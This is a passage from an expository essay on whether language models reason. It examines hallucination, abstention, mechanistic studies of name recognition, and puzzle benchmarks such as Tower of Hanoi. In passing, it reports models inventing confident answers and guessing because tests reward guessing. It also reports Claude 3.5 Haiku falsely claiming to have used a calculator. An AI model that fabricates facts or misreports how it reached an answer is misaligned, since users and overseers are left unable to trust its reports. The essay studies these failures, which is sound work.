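| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.46 |

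When wrong answers aren't penalized, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three times as often. A penalty for wrong answers puts GPT-5-mini far ahead, but a program that always abstained would score higher than either.

The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its training and reasoning ability had not changed, so a low hallucination rate can reflect a habit of abstaining rather than an ability to work out what is true. Models differ a lot in how often they abstain. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that when asked about little-known people, some models often decline, while others always produce a confident biography.

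Kalai and his co-authors also told four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had average scores below zero.

### The familiar-name switch

Lindsey and colleagues traced part of the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines whether it abstains. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply was an apology for having no record of him. But when they gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball".

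Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features inside the model, which are patterns of activity that push it to decline. These features become active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. So when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball".

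The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model named a sport seemingly at random, and sometimes picked chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed doubt. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so the switch is probably only part of the mechanism.

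The switch can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already identified similar signals, patterns that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film. Strengthening these patterns could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized or invent facts about people it didn't. The researchers found the patterns using a pretrained model, but they also affected refusals in its chat version, so later training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

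Results from 2026 show that this signal does not guarantee a reliable answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied several sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. Internal activity separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the smallest model was reliable about none of the 42 familiar athletes, and the largest about only 19. A model can also answer when its internal activity marks a name as unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's small model Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as Norlandia. Its internal activity perfectly separated invented names from real ones, yet it made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Strengthening one of the patterns that distinguished the names made it fabricate more.

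These studies support the idea that whether a model recognizes a subject affects whether it declines to answer, but the evidence comes mostly from small models. They don't show that the largest current chatbots use the same mechanism.

### Whether such a check is reasoning

The familiar-name switch responds to Karpathy's name whether or not the model knows any of his papers. It works much like a receptionist who lets in familiar faces and stops everyone else, which keeps out most intruders but also admits someone the company sacked yesterday. In a reasoned check, the model would recall who wrote the proposed paper and reject the answer if Karpathy wasn't one of them.

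If the switch meets the working definition of reasoning because the model's answer changes with the name, then ELIZA meets it too, because its replies changed with the user's keywords. Step 5 of the argument would then be true, but we would learn almost nothing about the system from it.

Abstaining can be easier for a system with less knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

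Another method comes closer to step 4 because it checks statements against one another. Kalai and his co-authors had a model answer each question twice, then asked the same model whether the answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. This works because guesses tend to vary, as the three birthdays did. But seeing that 3 July and 15 June are different dates takes very little reasoning, and the check misses any mistake the model makes both times.

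So step 4 fails for many unfamiliar names and arbitrary facts, where a system can prevent most errors by running a crude check and abstaining if the check fails. Step 4 is more plausible for a system that keeps answering new problems correctly without abstaining, because such a system can't rely on recognizing a name and can't have stored the answers to most of those problems.

### The "bullshit" thesis

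The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination" does, because "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model is trying to represent the world and occasionally misperceives it. They think a model produces text that looks as if a person wrote it, and that it does the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

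"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions.

This fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model for being right. The same is true of Bender's remark that chatbots are right only by chance. Models also decline to answer more often when a prompt raises the penalty for errors, whereas a speaker wholly indifferent to the truth would have no reason to treat likely and unlikely answers differently.

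Hicks and his co-authors could answer that although the developers care about truth, the model still doesn't. They may be right, but a calculator doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit. Trust in a sum should rest on whether the process that produced it depends on the numbers.

The term "bullshit" may suit particular answers better than whole systems. Lindsey and colleagues applied it only to cases such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to have used a calculator. An answer can be bullshit whether or not reasoning went into it. For example, a student who bluffs in a written exam may think hard about what the examiner is likely to believe.

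### Confabulation in people who reason

A bluffing student knows that the answer is a guess, but people who confabulate believe what they say. The split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel is a famous case, but healthy people confabulate too. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

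*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares language models to the brain, which, according to some theories, constantly generates predictions and can mistake them for evidence from outside. In this comparison, a model hallucinates when it treats a likely continuation as a supported one. The paper adds that telling a model to decline when unsure will be unreliable, because the model's assessment of whether its output is supported is part of what has failed.

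The people in the photograph experiment could reason, so one confabulated answer can't show that a speaker is unable to. At most, it shows that the speaker didn't check that answer properly. People may also make up fewer birthdays than chatbots because of something that has little to do with reasoning. Kalai and colleagues point out that a person who invents birthdays will soon be embarrassed, while most tests of language models reward the same behaviour.

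When a model contradicts something it has just read, that is better evidence against reasoning than when it invents a birthday. If it reads that yellow paint takes three years to fade to white and then says the paint will be white in two, it had all the information needed to avoid the mistake. A system that reasons should make that error less often than one that only writes what sounds right.

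## Experiments on whether reasoning reduces hallucination

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, as combining state-of-the-art reasoning with tools such as web browsing. But both made more false claims than the older model o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning prevents hallucination, which implies that models that reason better should make fewer things up. The table gives the percentages from the models' system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. The last column gives the remaining percentage, presumably abstentions.

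| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when a wrong answer loses less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall, but said the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models contain less knowledge.

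This is poor evidence that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too. The rise also didn't last. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, had an error rate of about 26% on SimpleQA, compared with about 75% for o4-mini, mostly because GPT-5-mini abstained more. Differences in how willing the models were to guess explain much of the puzzle of 2025.

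### Comparing models and comparing settings

Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning reduces hallucination. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. They also describe conflicting findings about the effect of training. One study found that models hallucinated less if developers trained them on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, but more if developers used only one of the two methods. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on demonstrations.

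Such studies mostly compare whole models, which differ in their data, rewards and size as well as in how they reason. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, propose a stricter test. Let ΔR be the change that some intervention makes to a model's reasoning ability, and ΔF the change it makes to the model's factual reliability. The intervention has what they call a joint adverse effect if

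ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, which researchers choose beforehand. Suppose both are two points. A training method that adds five points in mathematics and costs three in factual accuracy meets the condition, but one that costs a single point doesn't. Everything except the intervention has to stay the same, and the result has to be statistically secure.

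Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that established that better reasoning makes models less factually accurate, even when they relaxed the statistical requirements. They point out that this doesn't rule out such an effect. Many of the studies weren't designed to test for it. For example, one compared 12 separately trained systems without independently measuring their reasoning ability, so it couldn't show the effect.

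Their test looks for a trade-off. A simpler way to test whether reasoning reduces hallucination is to switch a single model's written reasoning on and off. Several recent models allow this, so researchers can hold the model's stored knowledge fixed.

### Remembering a single fact

Nobody can work out from first principles when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong year, 2019, with its reasoning off and the correct year, 2018, with its reasoning on. The written reasoning contained nothing useful, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run.

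In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini models and the open model Qwen3-32B on 2,000 questions, most of which ask for one fact. Half came from a corrected version of SimpleQA, and half from EntityQuestions, whose questions are fixed templates filled in with names. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of the first k was right. Reasoning raised that chance for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So reasoning could bring out facts that the models had stored but almost never produced without it.

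Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning didn't benefit more from reasoning than simple ones did. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come from breaking a hard question into easier ones, though there were few such questions, so the comparison is rough. In the next experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's written reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again.

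| What came before the answer | Right on SimpleQA-Verified | Right on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On a single try, meaningless filler produced about three quarters of the gain on the first set and more than four fifths on the second. The network runs again for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

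Filler never quite matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must also help. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong answer when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got it right. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This time it answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across the two question sets, lists of recalled facts beat filler of similar length, and on EntityQuestions they worked as well as the full reasoning. The researchers credit recalled facts with most of the benefit over many tries, though filler accounts for more of it on a single try.

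People similarly recite the alphabet to remember which letter comes after Q, and Kambhampati's comparison of written reasoning to mumbling that jogs the memory fits this well. A page of "Let me think." contains no premises to reason from, so these gains came mainly from better recall and provide little evidence about inference.

They also don't show how much less the model made up, because the table gives only the share of right answers. The rest could be wrong answers or abstentions, and the o3 figures show that this difference matters.

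Models also recall false facts this way, and their answers are then less likely to be right. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers didn't insert the false facts themselves.

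Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 7.50%. The net gain was about four points, but nearly a fifth of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. All five sizes showed both kinds of change and a net gain.

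In the spoiled cases, the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, longer reasoning adds no new evidence but gives the model more chances to abandon the right answer. This is plausible, but some of the changes may be due to chance, since an unsure model can give different answers on two runs with the same setting.

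### Working out what follows

Reasoning should help most with statements that the model can refute from the information it is given. Liu and colleagues tested this with *HalluWorld*, which has three settings. One uses simulated rooms. In the chess setting, a program takes a position from a real puzzle and plays 14 random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on having seen the position before. The program then asks, for example, whether one piece can capture another. Some questions give only a list of moves, without the board. In the third setting, the model reads a long record of another model's work at a computer and answers questions about what happened.

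The table shows how often two models gave false answers in each setting. Where the researchers tried several amounts of reasoning, the table gives the range of rates.

| Setting | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms | 4.8% | 4.8–5.0% | 7.2% | 7.7–8.1% |
| Chess | 48.3% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
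| Computer records | 13.6% | 3.4–5.9% | 20.8% | 13.8–19.7% |

On chess questions about a visible board, GPT-5.5 without reasoning got 47.3% wrong, about the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. When it had to count the captures in a list of moves without seeing a board, it got 85.4% wrong. With reasoning, it made no mistakes on either task. When reasoning was off, the model had only 256 tokens for its answer, which left little room to write out any working, whereas turning reasoning on gave it up to 16,000 more tokens to think with.

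In the simulated rooms, by contrast, more reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Most questions there were easy for both models. The hard ones were about what an action would cause, and on those Sonnet's error rate rose from 19.7% with no reasoning to 27.1% with the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events.

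Another possible reason is that the rules of chess are widely known, while the rooms have their own rules. In one level, a gate stays open once triggered, but in another with the same layout, it locks again when someone removes the key. Some versions display a notice that states the rule, and others leave the model to infer it. If the model hasn't seen enough to determine which rule applies, it can't work that out by thinking for longer. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because on one level Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning off made more errors with an accurate notice (42.0%) than with no notice (28.4%).

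Liu and colleagues also found that models often believed a written notice over what they had observed. Reasoning doesn't reliably correct misplaced trust. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models judge sources, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but largely ignored whether its numbers made sense, even though reasoning gave them room to check.

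The chess figures are the strongest experimental support for the idea that reasoning reduces hallucination. But they concern mistakes in reasoning, and for that kind of hallucination the idea is partly circular.

### Knowing when not to answer

With invented birthdays and battles, by contrast, the right response is often to abstain. *PHANTOMBENCH*, by Jung and Gonen, tested models with questions about things that don't exist, and included three runs with reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 explained the meaning of 67% of the invented terms, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, which isn't a reasoning model, explained 11%. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. But Gemma 3 12B, also not a reasoning model, explained 87%, so a model's general tendencies evidently matter a great deal.

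Jung and Gonen found the opposite when they compared reasoning levels within one model. When they raised the reasoning level of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium, the share of invented terms it explained fell from 55% to 41%, and the share for which it supplied a date fell from 55% to 31%. More reasoning seems to have helped this model abstain, although it still often made up answers. However, at the medium setting the model often ran out of tokens while reasoning, and Jung and Gonen counted only the attempts that reached an answer. If the unfinished attempts were the ones most likely to end in invention, the real improvement was smaller than these figures suggest.

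About a hundred of the questions on computer records in *HalluWorld* can't be answered from the records, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-5.5 answered anyway 19.2% of the time with reasoning off, 22.1% with low reasoning, 23.1% with medium, 15.7% with high and 21.4% at the highest setting. Each of these differences amounts to a handful of answers. By contrast, on questions about what had happened and why, reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from between 7% and 18%, depending on the type of question, to 3% or less.

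Following an argument and noticing that there is no basis for one may be different skills. A student can get better at solving equations without getting better at spotting a misprint in an exam question. Training may even make a model worse at noticing unanswerable questions if every question it practises on has an answer.

Web search often reduces this kind of hallucination with little need for reasoning. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search frequently declined to describe invented things, probably because the search found nothing. A model needs very little inference to conclude from empty results that something may not exist. Search helps less with obscure things that do exist, because the model may still misdescribe them even if the search finds a few pages. Some hospitals and other places also can't use search because they can't send their data outside.

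Abstaining doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models declined to answer and found false claims about related matters in 17% of them.

### Learning from discarded mistakes

The experiments so far switch reasoning on when a model answers, but reasoning could also affect hallucination during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt if its final answer is right, even if the earlier text contains nonsense. Suppose a model is asked for the world's highest mountain. It first writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself, and finally answers "Mount Everest". The reward makes all of that text more probable, including the false claim about Arizona.

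Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember such false facts. They trained six open models on factual questions and had another model find a false statement in the reasoning of attempts with correct final answers. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact as one of four options, and gave these questions to copies of the model saved before and after it received the reward.

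After training, the models chose their own rewarded false facts 4.83 percentage points more often. For comparison, they chose false facts from their reasoning about questions that weren't in the training only 0.17 points more often. The models memorized the false facts they had retracted about as strongly as the ones they had let stand.

The scoring rule described earlier for DeepSeek's R1-Zero may explain why the effect was largest on hard questions. If a share p of the attempts is right, each right attempt scores √((1 − p)/p). This score is about 0.6 when 12 of 16 attempts are right and about 3.9 when only one is, so training reinforces everything in that one lucky attempt more than six times as strongly. On hard factual questions, the lucky attempt may well contain false statements.

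In another test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was the correct answer. After training with the reward, the models picked it 7.23 points less often. So this training can make a model more likely to treat its own inventions as true and less likely to abstain. The effects are modest, the largest model had 30 billion parameters, and picking a false option from a list isn't the same as volunteering it in conversation. The experiment also doesn't meet Yu and colleagues' condition for a trade-off, because it measured memory for false facts and not whether the models' reasoning had improved.

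The retracted facts are a problem for the view that reasoning cures hallucination. Rejecting the idea that Everest is in Arizona should prevent a hallucination within that answer, but the training can make the model hallucinate the same idea later.

### What a low rate is evidence of

In ordinary use, hallucination has become fairly rare. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested its models on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web access to look for errors. About 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because one response contains many claims, the share of responses with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. OpenAI has since released stronger models. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than any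 earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure in its system card, and Anthropic measures false claims about the world separately from errors about the model's input.

These rates are far below o3's 33% on PersonQA, but the tests aren't comparable. PersonQA and SimpleQA are meant to draw out hallucinations, whereas most people ask chatbots about things that many others have written about.

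A figure like 0.8% doesn't by itself show that the model reasons, because a model can also keep its rate low by abstaining, looking things up or having read a lot about a subject, none of which needs much reasoning. Only its record on problems it has to work out is direct evidence of reasoning. GPT-5.5 is wrong about half the time on unfamiliar chess positions without written reasoning and almost never with it, and the best explanation is that it is working the positions out.

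That part of the argument still holds, but it depends on a system solving new problems correctly and no longer has much to do with hallucination. GPT-5.5 tracked every capture on a hidden chessboard, but it also answered about a fifth of the questions that had no answer.

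## Whether success survives unfamiliar wording and tasks

Someone who knows how to multiply can work out the product of two numbers they have never seen together, while someone who has only memorized the times table can't multiply numbers beyond twelve. Similarly, changing a problem's familiar names, wording or rules while keeping its logic should make language models do worse if they mostly rely on retrieval, but shouldn't matter much if they mostly reason.

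Neither prediction is exact, because approximate retrieval can still work after small changes, such as new names, and a reasoner can slip on unfamiliar material, as most people would if they had to add numbers written in Roman numerals. The size of the drop in performance and the kind of mistake therefore both matter.

### Two measures of stability

Højer, who treats a model as a fixed map from contexts to next-token probabilities, proposes two measures. Transformation invariance concerns changes that leave the logic alone. Let x be a prompt, t(x) a rewording with the same logic, and κ(· | x) the probabilities the model gives to each continuation. The model is invariant to within ε if, for every such rewording,

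V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. V is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the yellow rooms in Hinton's riddle need painting, and it answers "no" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.08 and something else with 0.02 (the figures here are invented). If we replace "fades" with "loses its colour", the probabilities become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.20 + 0.17 + 0.03) = 0.20, so ε is at least 0.20 for this model.

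Inferential invariance concerns how reliably the model applies a rule. Whenever a conclusion y follows from premises x by that rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose we test the model on the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". It gives the right conclusion a probability of 0.99 when the premises are about rain and wet streets, 0.95 when they use the made-up word "blickets", and 0.70 when they imply that whales are fish. Then δ is 0.30, the difference between 1 and the lowest of these probabilities.

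A model needs to do well on both measures, because one that answered "no" to every question would have a perfect ε of 0 but get the three-year paint wrong. For reasoning models, it makes more sense to change the definitions slightly and compare only the final answers. A reasoning model might begin its written reasoning with "First" for one wording and "Let's" for another, which makes the distance large even if both attempts reach the same answer.

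Højer argues that if rewording a question changes the meaning of a model's answer, the model's apparent reasoning "surely reflects data-induced regularities rather than logical inference". This standard is too strict, because rewording often changes people's answers too.

### School problems, base 9 and ciphers

Three well-known studies from 2023 and 2024 tested models on altered problems. For *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models 11 tasks, each in its usual form and under changed rules. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 9, where nine is written as 10. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and then 1 + 2 + 6 makes nine again.

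GPT-4 got nearly every sum right in base 10 but did far worse in base 9. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anybody uses. A pupil who understood carrying would find base 9 no harder than base 8. But GPT-4 still did much better than chance in the unfamiliar bases, so it wasn't just repeating sums it had memorized.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the rule the same and varied the answer. They had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same work whatever the message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Apparently it was partly guessing what people would write. The researchers repeated the test in 2024 on o1-preview. Its training for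 reasoning helped a great deal, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one version to another and were usually lower than on the originals, though the strongest models lost very little. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%, and by about 17% for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

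The models subtracted the small kiwis, which suggests they were using a rule of thumb that every number in a school problem is meant to be used. This rule is general and usually works, so the models weren't recalling one stored problem, but they weren't following the premises either.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another Apple team tested models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them:

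- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
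- Blocks World is the block-stacking task on which Kambhampati's group had tested GPT-4.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart. Written reasoning didn't help on the smallest puzzles and sometimes made results worse. It helped on medium ones, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

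A comparison between two puzzles provides the most interesting evidence for retrieval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, usually going wrong at about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the model's training data. This is plausible, but the model may also have failed because River Crossing requires searching and backtracking, whereas a simple rule determines each move in Tower of Hanoi.

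The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, which makes three main objections.

The strongest objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, yet Apple's program scored the models as failing. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these items from their revised version, but point out that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So River Crossing is hard when there are very few safe moves, as with the smaller boat, and not simply when there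 are many pairs.

Lawsen also objected that long solutions exceed a model's token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks, whereas 15 disks would need nearly 330,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but accuracy had already collapsed with far fewer. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, whereas with 8 disks the models typically made an illegal move at about move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks.

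The last objection is that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Lawsen says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Even with more trials, this would be weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could recall it.

### Small slips in long tasks

A person who knows the method for Tower of Hanoi might still make a mistake writing out 255 moves without any disks to look at. Raju and Netrapalli explain the collapse similarly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026). They assume that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies build up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

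Their formula for accuracy uses the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

The table applies it to Tower of Hanoi, with c as the number of moves and an invented noise rate of 0.0001.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
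|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, so a steep collapse needn't mean the model has switched from a good method to a bad one. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one.

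The kinds of mistakes models make also suggest slips. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models got most steps right but repeatedly failed at a few. When writing out a board with a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one, errors that both look like losing count. The researchers then had the models predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and vote on the next move. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%.

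Splitting the task into steps helps even more with Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that asks for each move separately and takes votes on the answer. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each request, the model received only the current position of the disks and replied with one move and the position after it. The result shows that models can make each move and update the disks reliably when voting corrects their errors, but not that a model can write out the whole solution in a single response.

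Slips don't explain all of Apple's results. They are a poor explanation for an error on the fourth move of a river crossing, and they don't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

### Models from 2026

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who blames the Apple results on a training quirk, told Quanta Magazine, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody seems to have published a test of this claim that reruns Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

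*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication, though it uses slightly older models. It tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four others on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The strongest models got further than the rest, and GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed stable on River Crossing, but no model was best on every puzzle. On a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level of difficulty, and every model failed the fifth.

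Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually instead of collapsing, so they conclude that the models use brittle rules of thumb. Their own arithmetic contradicts the premise that the decline would be gradual. They estimate the chance of solving a puzzle as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each step right and L is the number of steps. If p is 99%, the chance of solving the puzzle falls from 73% for 31 steps to 8% for 255.

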